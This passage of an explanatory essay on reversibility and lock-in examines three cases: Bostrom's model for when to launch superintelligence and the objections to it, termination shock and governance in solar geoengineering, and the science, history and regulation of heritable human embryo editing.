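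Suppose that *P* starts at 50 per cent and *m* is 2.5 per cent. If *r* is 10 per cent, the launch should wait until *P* has fallen to 20 per cent, which takes about 9 years. If *r* is only 1 per cent, the rule accepts any risk up to 71 per cent, so the launch should happen at once. If *r* is 50 per cent, the wait is about 5 years. (A continuous rate of 50 per cent removes about 39 per cent of the risk in a year, which is why this is longer than the 3.9 years in Bostrom's table.)

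Now let *m* be the yearly risk that some other existential catastrophe ends humanity's prospects, and set it at 0.1 per cent. With *r* at 10 per cent, the launch should wait until *P* is about 1 per cent, which takes about 39 years instead of 9. The AI system is as dangerous as before and safety research is progressing just as fast, so the extra 30 years come only from the change in *m*, which previously measured an individual's risk of death.

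The longer wait would harm people alive today. Launching after 39 years instead of 9 would raise humanity's chance of a good outcome from 79 to 95 per cent, but it would lower the chance that someone with a 2.5 per cent yearly risk of death reaches that outcome from 64 to 37 per cent.

The figure of 0.1 per cent is only an illustration. If the background risk to humanity were 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 17 years. People who think the world is very dangerous without superintelligence therefore have a reason to launch earlier, even if they care only about humanity's survival.

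### When future generations count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes a well-known argument for putting safety before speed. Bostrom points out that very advanced technology could support an enormous population across the reachable universe, so every year of delay prevents a vast number of lives worth living. He still argues that anyone who wants as much happiness as possible should maximise the chance of reaching that future at all, even if that means arriving later.

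Suppose a successful civilisation would flourish at a steady level for a billion years. Delaying it by a year loses a billionth of that future. Adding one percentage point to the chance of losing it entirely creates an expected loss of a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years. On this view, even a very long delay can be right if it makes existential catastrophe less likely.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* does not accept this as a reason to slow AI down. It argues that AI's connection with extinction doesn't justify a special framework, when people judge housing policy, medical decisions and even wars by ordinary standards.

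Many positions lie between counting only present people and giving every possible future person equal weight. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the launch risk would fall from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Every launch in Bostrom's full table moved back by at least four years, so the case for hurrying depends on giving future generations almost no weight.

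### Consent and other objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't require unanimity, which he admits would amount to a ban. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sensible passenger would decline.

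The taxi example doesn't refute Bostrom's calculation, because saving five minutes is a trivial gain and he is describing an enormous one. But the driver does at least ask the passenger. Bostrom responded to a similar complaint on the forum by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He was describing the consequences of different launch dates, regardless of who should choose among them.

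This reply is partly fair, but the comparison with surgery fails because each heart patient risks only their own life and can choose their own date, while a superintelligence would be launched on everyone at once. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and he argues that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the best wait. Any launch date would therefore expose some people to a risk that is against their own interests, even by his measure.

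The researcher Jan Kulveit raised a related objection, that people care not only about the length and quality of their own lives but also about their children being happy and the world not ending. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for parents favours an earlier one. He conceded that a wish for the world to continue would require a separate analysis, which he had not done.

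Commenters disagree about how strong that wish is. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, although he cites no survey. Another commenter thinks people care mainly about those already alive, and cites falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question about human extinction did not regard it as uniquely bad. Neither shows whether people would accept the risk Häggström describes.

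Other objections concern who would benefit. Bostrom's model assumes that everyone receives the longer life. Suppose instead that one person in ten lives for another 1,400 years and the rest still have 40. The average is then 176 years, so launching raises average life expectancy whenever the risk is below 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain. Bostrom treats most questions about who shares in the benefits as outside his paper's scope. The model also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to a small group that controls the superintelligence.

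One critic pointed out that the simple model assigns the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 per cent of the population. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live longer. The critic argued that anyone who cares about the future should think the gamble even worse than that plan, because the plan would leave 3 per cent alive to rebuild. Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

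Better medicine may also greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would make waiting less harmful. If people could be confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would do about as much harm as a wait of less than 10 years does now. He does not estimate how likely that is without superintelligence. A reader who thinks such medicine is probable should favour a longer delay than Bostrom recommends in most of his tables.

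### Is a postponed benefit lost for good?

Someone who dies during a delay loses the benefit permanently, but humanity can still gain it later. Moral views differ on whether the later benefit is an equally good substitute. On an impersonal view, one person's long and healthy life in the next century can make up for another person missing that chance in this one, while on a person-affecting view, no one else's life can make up for that loss. Extinction is irreversible on both views because it leaves no one to enjoy a substitute.

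The reference entry *Astronomical waste* distinguishes what is lost if humanity delays expanding into space from what is lost if it never expands. It notes that writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean extinction, and suggests keeping the phrase for the loss from delay.

Waiting is also easier to reverse than launching. A government that decides to wait can still launch next year, but if it launches a misaligned superintelligence, it may never get another chance to choose.

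That advantage would disappear if a delay never ended. Bostrom compares decision-makers who keep extending a delay to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each new group might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, even as others died. Some proposals, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's ban, have no fixed end date. If humanity could reach most of its potential only with superintelligence, never building it would be an existential catastrophe. An endless ban would be a case of lock-in, but a later generation could still lift it unless its enforcers had become too powerful to remove.

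## Could a solar geoengineering programme be stopped once it had begun?

Governments could stop a programme of stratospheric aerosol injection by grounding the aircraft, and its cooling would fade within years. In that respect it would be much easier to undo than a gene drive. But the warming the particles had offset would return just as quickly, so governments that had run a large programme for decades might find it too dangerous to stop.

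### How the cooling works and why it fades

In the best-studied version, aircraft would release sulphur about 18 kilometres up, where it would form tiny sulphate particles that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Sulphur from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo measurably cooled the planet in this way for more than a year, according to the University of Chicago's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable*.

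Baum says the particles stay up for five or ten years, while Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, says 12 to 18 months. The shorter figure fits observations much better. The Pinatubo cloud thinned by roughly two-thirds a year, and climate modellers usually assume that sulphate lasts about a year. Operators would therefore have to keep replacing the particles.

A solar geoengineering programme might have to continue for a very long time, because the particles it uses to reflect sunlight don't remove carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide would go on making the oceans more acidic, and its warming effect would return if the programme stopped before people had removed enough of the gas from the air.

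### What happens after a sudden stop

A rough calculation shows how quickly the heat would return. Suppose a programme masks 1°C of warming and the injections stop overnight. Assume that 37 per cent of the particles are left after one year, 14 per cent after two, and so on. Assume also that the land and the upper ocean respond with a time constant of four years, a typical value in simple climate models. After *t* years, the share of the warming that is still masked is

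(4*e*^(−*t*/4) − *e*^(−*t*))/3.

| Time since the injections stopped | Masked warming that has returned |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% |
| 1 year | 8% |
| 2 years | 24% |
| 5 years | 62% |
| 10 years | 89% |

This leaves out the deep ocean, which responds over centuries and would delay the last part of the warming. Even so, most of the masked warming would return within a decade, or about 3.6°C for a programme masking 4°C. Detailed climate models also produce very fast warming. In *Transient climate–carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering* (2007), Matthews and Caldeira found that an abrupt stop could warm the planet up to 20 times as fast as it was warming when they wrote.

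This rapid warming is called termination shock, and much of the damage comes from its speed. Baum gives the example of a farmer who cannot tell which crops to plant because the right crops for the region keep changing.

A planned wind-down would avoid most of the shock. If operators reduced the cooling evenly over 50 years, the same 1°C would return at about 0.2°C a decade, which is close to the pace of warming in recent decades. Countries are already causing a similar effect by accident as they switch to clean energy, which reduces sulphur pollution from fossil fuels. Roberts estimates that this pollution hides around 0.5°C of warming, which will emerge as the switch continues. However, a wind-down only slows the warming, and people would also have to remove the carbon dioxide to avoid it.

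The risk of stopping a programme depends as much on its size as on how quickly it ends. The physicist David Keith, a prominent advocate of research on the subject, told a New York panel in September 2026 that 25 years of work had found no "showstopper" risks. *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) makes clear that he was talking about relatively small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres. Suddenly ending a programme that masks half a degree of warming could cause at most half a degree of rapid warming. Keith's assurance would no longer apply if emissions continued and governments kept increasing the cooling to offset them.

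### Could a disaster halt the injections?

Baum agrees that under normal circumstances only incompetent or malicious operators would stop. But he fears that a war or a pandemic would prevent the operators from flying. Rapid warming would then harm people already weakened by the first disaster. He calls this a "double catastrophe" and thinks it could even cause human extinction, which is why he treats the technology as a great downside dilemma.

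*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) objected that researchers had studied how bad a termination shock would be but had hardly asked how likely it was. The paper examined how terrorist attacks, natural disasters and political decisions might cause one. It concluded that a programme should withstand all but the most extreme catastrophes if operators kept backup equipment and a few powerful countries ran it by agreement.

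If injections stopped for six months and then resumed at the normal rate, a programme masking 1°C of warming would, by a rough calculation, lose less than 0.1°C of its cooling, even at the worst point. Operators would therefore have months to repair their aircraft or hand the work to another country.

Parker and Irvine assume that governments will pay for idle aircraft year after year, and that at least one capable country will still be able to fly them after a disaster. Baum's scenario requires a disaster that grounds every participant's aircraft for years while the programme is masking a lot of warming. Even then, it would end in extinction only if nobody anywhere could adapt to the heat, which is a much stronger claim than that many people would die.

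Parker and Irvine's position is closer to Baum's than it looks, because the extreme catastrophes they set aside are the ones that worry Baum. Nuclear war is the hardest case to judge. It could ground several countries' aircraft at once, but Baum notes that smoke from burning cities would also cool the planet, so the masked warming might not be felt in full until the smoke had cleared. The evidence so far suggests that a lasting accidental halt is unlikely, but this conclusion depends heavily on the programme being well run.

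### Could governments choose to stop?

The incentive to keep a programme going makes an accidental halt unlikely, but it also makes a deliberate one difficult, which would be a case of lock-in. A politician who ended the programme would be blamed for the heat that followed. Companies with contracts to supply it would lobby for renewal, as would countries whose harvests had come to depend on it.

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon is among those who fear this outcome. In *Sleepwalking into lock-in?* (2019), she argues that the danger starts with research, which can lead a society towards deployment without anyone having properly decided on it, and so harm people not yet born.

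Lock-in becomes much worse if governments use the cooling as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, an essay by a former supporter of research, lists this "moral hazard" among the familiar objections. Every year of continued emissions would add to the warming masked by the particles and make the programme harder to stop. If governments instead cut emissions and removed carbon dioxide while the particles kept temperatures down, the masked warming would shrink and stopping would become easier. Nobody has run such a programme, so predictions about which path governments would take rest on analogies and on opinions of governments, though the slow progress in cutting emissions so far supports the pessimistic view.

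The first few years of injections would therefore be reversible, at least for temperature, because governments could stop and return to roughly the earlier climate. Once the injections were masking several degrees of warming, stopping quickly would cause enormous harm. No sharp line separates these situations, and a government might well pass from the first to the second without making a decision that felt momentous.

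### What people could learn before starting

If a solar geoengineering programme becomes harder to stop the longer it runs, it matters how much people can learn before starting it. Mary Church, an environmental campaigner, argues in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026) that nobody can test the effects of solar geoengineering without using it on a large scale for a long time. She wants governments to rule it out permanently. A United Nations Environment Programme working paper of May 2026 also stressed that small outdoor experiments can reveal little, but it called for more research, a recommendation Church criticises.

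Keith thinks scientists already know a great deal, and that the greater need is for an assessment people trust. Dakota Gruener, who runs the research organisation Reflective, is less confident. She writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Reflective has published a list of 45 research activities intended to settle the question. Estimates of some basic aerosol physics still differ by a factor of two.

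Laboratory work, better models and measurements of the next large eruption will resolve some of this uncertainty. But an eruption is a single pulse, so measuring one can't show how the climate would respond to decades of steady injection. Experiments on particles also can't show how countries would behave once they depended on the programme. Church is right about those gaps, but they do not establish that a permanent ban is best. Whether it is also depends on how bad warming would be without the technology.

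### A company with a product to sell

No national government had championed solar geoengineering by June 2026, according to Green's *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream*. The best-funded private developer is Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company that three physicists founded in 2023. It has raised $75 million from investors and wants to sell governments the particles, the means of spreading them and a system for monitoring them. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) describes a 2023 investor presentation in which the company envisaged full global deployment as early as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

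For years the company kept its material secret and required outside scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements to study it. In May 2026 it published six papers. Its first design is a ball of amorphous silica half a micron across. Amorphous silica is used as a food additive and differs from the crystalline dust that harms stonecutters. A second design, still under development, has a silica shell around a core of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone.

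The core is there because particles that reflect sunlight also absorb some heat, which warms the stratosphere. According to Stardust's *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), silica alone could reflect a substantial fraction of 1 per cent of sunlight before exceeding the company's own safety limit on this heating, and the second design might reflect more than 1 per cent.

Scientists who commented in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* (2026) thought some of the work was good but the safety claims were premature. Ali Akherati of Reflective pointed out that the company had measured chemical reactions at room temperature, far from stratospheric conditions. He added that sulphuric acid would coat the particles in the stratosphere, giving them a surface much like that of the sulphate they were meant to improve on. Keith praised the research on coatings, but he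 judged the dispersal method to be a few orders of magnitude short of practical use. He also saw no reason to expect the particles to be less risky than sulphate, which scientists understand far better.

Reports conflict on whether Stardust tested its particles outdoors in 2026, but the tests expected in April appear not to have gone ahead. In March, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that experiments could begin as early as April, and a scientist quoted in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* (2026) expected contained tests "this month". The plan was reportedly to draw stratospheric air into a modified jet and expose the particles to it on board, without releasing any. But SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in its tracker of outdoor experiments, cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for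 outdoor tests. In June, WAMC's *A solar geoengineering company* (2026) described it as still working in the laboratory.

Stardust had run outdoor tests earlier. The 2023 presentation mentioned low-altitude experiments with "test particles". The company told SRM360 that these were checks of its measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke seen at air shows.

A private supplier could make a programme harder to stop, and could also make it more likely to stop suddenly. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist quoted in Temple's *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*, warns that investors' expectations could "drive the timelines". The same pressure would presumably continue after deployment, because the company would earn money only while governments kept buying. If a programme relied on a patented particle that only one firm could make, that firm's bankruptcy could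 interrupt the programme. Governments could guard against this by stockpiling sulphur, which is cheap and has many suppliers, or by insisting on the right to make the particles themselves.

### Could one actor do it alone?

The World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) raised the possibility that a rogue state or individual might hijack the technology. This sounds plausible because dozens of governments and a few billionaires could afford it. Smith and Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years.

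The American start-up Make Sunsets has already tried solar geoengineering on a tiny scale, releasing balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without permission. The Mexican government responded with a ban. The company's co-founder Luke Iseman said in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) explored how private groups might go much further with large numbers of small high-altitude balloons.

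Newer work from Harvard is more reassuring. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate. The particles last only about a year, so a rogue would have to keep up a huge operation indefinitely, and everyone would have time to notice. Erin Sikorsky, a former US intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States or China "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to".

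Her argument doesn't help much if the actor is the United States or China. A nuclear-armed state that wanted to cool its own territory after a deadly heatwave could afford the aircraft, and other countries might not dare to shoot them down. Such a state is much more worrying than a billionaire with balloons. In solar geoengineering, the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for all of them, is therefore mainly a danger among large states.

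It would also matter whether particles could be traced to whoever released them. Waxman, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argue that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. One of them co-founded Stardust, whose particle designs allow for embedded markers. These markers might help identify whose particles were in the air, but a state acting in secret would be unlikely to add them.

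### Whose consent would it need?

The dispute over consent began long before anyone was ready to deploy solar geoengineering. Harvard's SCoPEx project proposed to release at most a couple of kilograms of material from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure the effects. In 2021 its scientists planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any material. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that Saami opponents said the project violated their philosophy towards the Earth and would not address the causes of climate change. The organisers cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

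The flight could not have affected the climate, but the objection was largely about what the research would lead to and who had agreed to it. If McKinnon is right that research can drift into deployment, people who wait for a physically dangerous experiment before objecting may be too late. But stopping harmless experiments may leave governments in a climate emergency knowing less about a technology they are tempted to use anyway.

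Nearly 600 academics and some 2,000 civil society organisations, by IO+'s count, have gone further and called for an international non-use agreement. They want governments to ban outdoor experiments as well as deployment, and to stop funding the technology's development. African ministers have taken several decisions in the same direction, according to Church, and support is growing among Pacific island states. The Council of the European Union took a milder position in April 2026, calling for a moratorium on deployment to reinforce the existing one under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. The existing moratorium cannot be enforced, and the United States never joined the convention.

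The field is growing. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The organisers offered travel money to Indigenous, youth and Global South leaders. Still, people from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities made up a small share of participants, according to *Big ambitions, bigger questions* (2026) by DSG, a nonprofit that works to include such communities in these debates.

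Their absence matters because the effects would differ from place to place. A 2022 modelling study found that solar geoengineering could lower the number of people at risk of malaria in some regions and raise it in others, including by about 100 million across West Africa. Mohammed Mofizur Rahman, one of the scientists involved, says in *This technology could alter the entire planet* that the technology would be "redistributing the risk from one place to another".

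E&E News' *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* reports that Stardust's leaders have said they would allow its technology to be used only if a national government decided on it, a condition that would let one country choose the climate for everybody. In Meyer (2025), the chief executive says "global governments" must authorise deployment, which could mean anything from a handful of large powers to the whole United Nations.

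Requiring every government to agree would be too strict, since one cool, wealthy country could then deny relief to many hot, poor ones. Iseman has a point when he says that nobody asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change, because inaction also imposes risks on people who never accepted them. That is a reason to include those people in the decision, but it doesn't give individual balloon owners the authority to make it.

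Parker and Irvine's safeguard against a sudden halt is a programme run by a few powerful countries, which would satisfy very few people who care about consent. Broader agreement might delay the start of a programme, but it would also give more countries a reason to keep it running safely and to help wind it down. People alive several decades after a programme began would have the most at stake in how it ended, and many of them cannot be consulted because they are children or not yet born. Governments that began a programme could protect them by limiting how much warming it masked and by cutting emissions fast enough for later governments to end it.

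## Can edits to inherited human genes be undone?

A child who grows from an edited embryo carries the edit in trillions of cells, and doctors have no way to remove it from all of them. The child's descendants may or may not inherit it. A harmless edit made in a few thousand people would stay so rare in the human population that it would hardly matter whether anyone could remove it.

### The child, the descendants and the species

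People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If someone with an edit in only one copy has two children, there is a one-in-four chance that neither inherits it, in which case that branch of the family permanently loses the edit. Someone with the edit in both copies passes it to every child, but the grandchildren may not inherit it. A carrier with one edited copy could also use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose an embryo without the edit. A family could therefore remove an edit within a generation or two, if its members knew about it and could afford IVF.

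Suppose 1,000 people have both copies of a gene edited. They carry 2,000 of the roughly 16 billion copies of that gene in the world, or one in 8 million. If the edit doesn't affect how many children people have, that share should stay about the same, because on average a carrier with two children passes on as many edited copies as they have. A gene drive, by contrast, spreads because it copies itself.

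Clinics would have to edit an enormous number of embryos to make an edited gene common worldwide. In the United States, IVF accounted for about 96,000 births in 2023, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). If clinics edited both copies of a gene in that many children every year for 30 years, edited copies would make up only one in 2,800 of the world's copies of that gene.

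Undark reports that experts concluded edits would be difficult to remove from the population once introduced. A government would have to trace the carriers and control whether they had children. But an edit that is impossible to remove could still be too rare to do much harm to the species.

Social pressure could lock in enhancement, making it hard to reverse, long before the edited genes were common. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would edit reluctantly. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour. If enough parents paid to give their children an advantage at school or work, others might feel they had to follow, even if they all wished that nobody had started.

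Inequality could have a similar effect. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy warned in May 2025 that enhancement for a privileged few might create a new branch of human evolution. That would require enhanced people to have children mostly with one another for many generations. Long before then, a rich minority could use its advantages to protect its access to the technology.

### How an edit can go wrong

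The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which embryos do poorly. Zimmer (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers cut out a mutation in a gene called *EYS*. The repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost the whole chromosome. CRISPR can also cut in the wrong place.

Even when the editor works, it may change only some of an embryo's cells, a result called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of the cells have a harmful change and the clinic tests five at random, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five look healthy. In practice, clinics usually take cells from the embryo's outer layer, while the fetus develops from the inner cells, so the sample is not random.

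Mosaicism also makes inheritance unpredictable. A child whose egg or sperm cells lack the edit will not pass it on, but a healthy child could pass on a harmful change that is mainly in their egg or sperm cells.

An accurate edit can still be a mistake, because many genes have several effects. Two copies of the sickle cell variant cause a painful blood disease, but one copy protects against malaria. Removing the variant from every embryo would be a worse idea in a region with malaria than in one without it.

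### He Jiankui's experiment

Three children in China are the only people publicly known to have grown from edited embryos. According to The Economist's *Designing babies* (2025), He Jiankui, a biologist at the Southern University of Science and Technology, advertised in the late 2010s for HIV-positive couples who wanted children through IVF. He used CRISPR to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that helps HIV enter cells. Some people naturally have a variant that protects them from the virus, and he hoped to give the children the same protection. He announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018, and the third child was born the following year.

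The edits did not reproduce the natural variant. Both twins had new changes to *CCR5* that nobody had studied in people, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene, so she could probably still catch HIV. He Jiankui knew this before the embryos were transferred and went ahead. Outside scientists who looked at his data also saw signs of mosaicism, in which cells in the same body carry different edits. People who lack the CCR5 protein are more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus, so even completely successful edits would have increased that risk.

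The children had little to gain from the edits, because only their fathers had HIV and clinics can wash the virus out of semen, which He Jiankui's team did. The parents' consent was also poor. The consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine project, and He Jiankui helped obtain consent for his own experiment. Chinese rules kept people with HIV out of fertility clinics, so the couples had a strong reason to accept his offer.

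He Jiankui kept the pregnancies secret from the public and from most of his profession, so most scientists could not object until after the twins had been born. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, but none raised a public alarm. A Shenzhen court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents. An honest review could have stopped the transfer of an embryo that was only partly edited.

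In December 2019 the court convicted He of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (Stein, 2025) reports that since his release, He has gone "from repentant to defiant" and vowed to resume work on gene-edited babies.

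He Jiankui was good enough at the laboratory work to produce living children from edited embryos. But a competent developer also foresees failures, corrects them and judges well whether to proceed, and he did very badly at all three. His case is weak evidence about gene-editing scientists in general, because those who decided not to start a pregnancy caused no scandal. It does show that someone with ordinary resources could take this step alone, and that punishing him afterwards did not reverse the edits.

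### The Columbia experiments

Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University has tested a gentler method called base editing, which chemically changes a single letter of DNA and cuts only one of its two strands. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on one-cell embryos with two targets. One was *PCSK9*, a gene whose loss lowers cholesterol. The other was a pair of genes, *HBG1* and *HBG2*, where the edit makes the body continue producing a fetal form of haemoglobin that eases sickle cell disease. The researchers let the embryos divide, separated many of them into single cells and read the DNA. They also used ordinary CRISPR at the same sites for comparison. They did not start any pregnancies.

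When the team injected the editor as a finished protein, 61 per cent of the 77 cells tested had the intended change in both copies of *PCSK9*, 23 per cent had it in one copy, and 16 per cent had no edit. The chromosomes carrying the target genes were intact in all 117 base-edited cells examined. With CRISPR, more than a third of the tests at the target sites found no DNA to copy, which can mean that the cell had lost or rearranged that stretch.

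How the researchers delivered the editor strongly affected how far the embryos developed. None of the 19 embryos that received it as mRNA, the instructions for making the protein, got beyond the first few cell divisions. When the team injected the protein itself into fertilised eggs, 8 of 25 embryos reached a later stage, as did 4 of 12 when they injected it together with the sperm.

Of the nine embryos in which the team compared individual cells, seven were mosaics. By the time of most injections, the egg had already copied its chromosomes, so the editor had to change four copies of the gene instead of two. Jerabek and colleagues think editing would have to happen earlier, about 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation. The editor also changed DNA outside its target. With the *HBG* guide (the molecule that directs the editor to its target), it made unwanted edits at 11 of the 14 suspect sites.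 At the worst site, about 37 per cent of the DNA readings showed the change. With the *PCSK9* guide, it made unwanted edits at only one site, less than 1 per cent of the time.

The June preprint reported no large deletions after base editing. The study *Nature* published in September 2026 did report some, though far fewer than with CRISPR, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. The published title, *Highly efficient base editing at PCSK9 and normal human embryo development* (as given in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks*, 2026), no longer includes the phrase "without chromosomal alterations". Some experiments succeeded in every cell, but Egli says embryos cannot currently be edited safely for patients.

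This is how research before use should work. The team found the problem while the embryos were still in the laboratory, so it harmed no child. But they followed the embryos for only about a week, and no such experiment can show what an edit does to someone at 50. Studies of animals and of people who naturally have the same variant can help predict later effects. Some effects may still appear only in the first edited people, who would be unable to undo the edit.

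### Companies and permissive countries

Several companies want to take embryo editing further. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $30 million from backers including the Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman (Fortune, 2025). *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that Preventive's executives had privately discussed finding an interested couple with a genetic disease. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research had shown the method to be safe. Long said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

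Cathy Tie launched Origin Genomics in New York in March 2026, after her previous company closed. Families with inherited diseases donate embryos, and Origin's scientists test gene editors on stem cells from those embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift its restrictions, and Origin has said it will operate only in the United States. Tie was briefly married to He Jiankui but says he is not involved in the company.

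Tie argues that hundreds of millions of people have diseases that editing could prevent. Most couples at risk can already avoid passing one on by testing their IVF embryos and choosing a healthy one, but this doesn't work if every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that couples in this position have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Undark also cites a 2020 report by American and British science academies, which estimated that there might be 200 such couples in India affected by the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa affected by sickle cell disease.

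Editing might also help couples who produce very few embryos. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have invested in Origin, went through several rounds of IVF to avoid a mutation that causes bowel cancer. They got one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Delaying embryo editing would do little harm to most families, because embryo testing works for them, but a couple like this may run out of time.

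Some people in the field want to move much faster. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biotechnology entrepreneur Max Berry said that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three professional societies think that understanding the risks alone would take much more than a decade. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, cites a Bloomberg report that another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, might begin human trials with edited embryos in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. The unilateralist's curse would apply even if only one country allowed this, because the most optimistic clinic could go first and the children could live anywhere.

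### Bans, moratoria and consensus

Embryo editing is illegal or blocked by funding restrictions in 70 countries, according to Fortune. The United States bans it indirectly, through a passage of about 100 words that Congress adds to its spending bills every year. The passage stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. The ban would lapse if Congress left the passage out.

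In 2015 the organisers of the first international summit on human gene editing said heritable editing should not go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. In 2019, after He Jiankui's experiment, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing for a fixed period. They included David Liu, whose laboratory had developed base editing, and Paul Berg, who had helped organise the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. After the moratorium, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and found broad consensus among its own people.

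The three societies called for a ten-year moratorium in 2025. After the Columbia preprint, the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler called for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026).

Nobody has settled what would count as consensus. Berry cited a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But in 16 of those countries, most people also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A company and its opponents could each cite the survey to claim that the public already agrees with them. If consensus means that almost nobody objects, the moratorium would probably never end. Judging one use at a time makes more sense, since people may agree about editing genes for a fatal childhood disease but not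 for height.

### Editing many genes at once

The diseases that kill most people involve many genes, each with a small effect. Polygenic editing would change several variants of these genes in one embryo. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) predict in *Heritable polygenic editing* that it will become feasible within three decades. In their model, editing up to ten variants could cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent. They also found that editing could greatly reduce the risk of coronary artery disease and Alzheimer's disease.

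By a rough calculation, ten edits that contributed equally and independently would each have to lower the odds of diabetes by about a third to achieve this. Most of the common variants linked to the disease have far weaker effects. The edited variants would also have to be causes of the disease, rather than merely lie near the causes on the chromosome.

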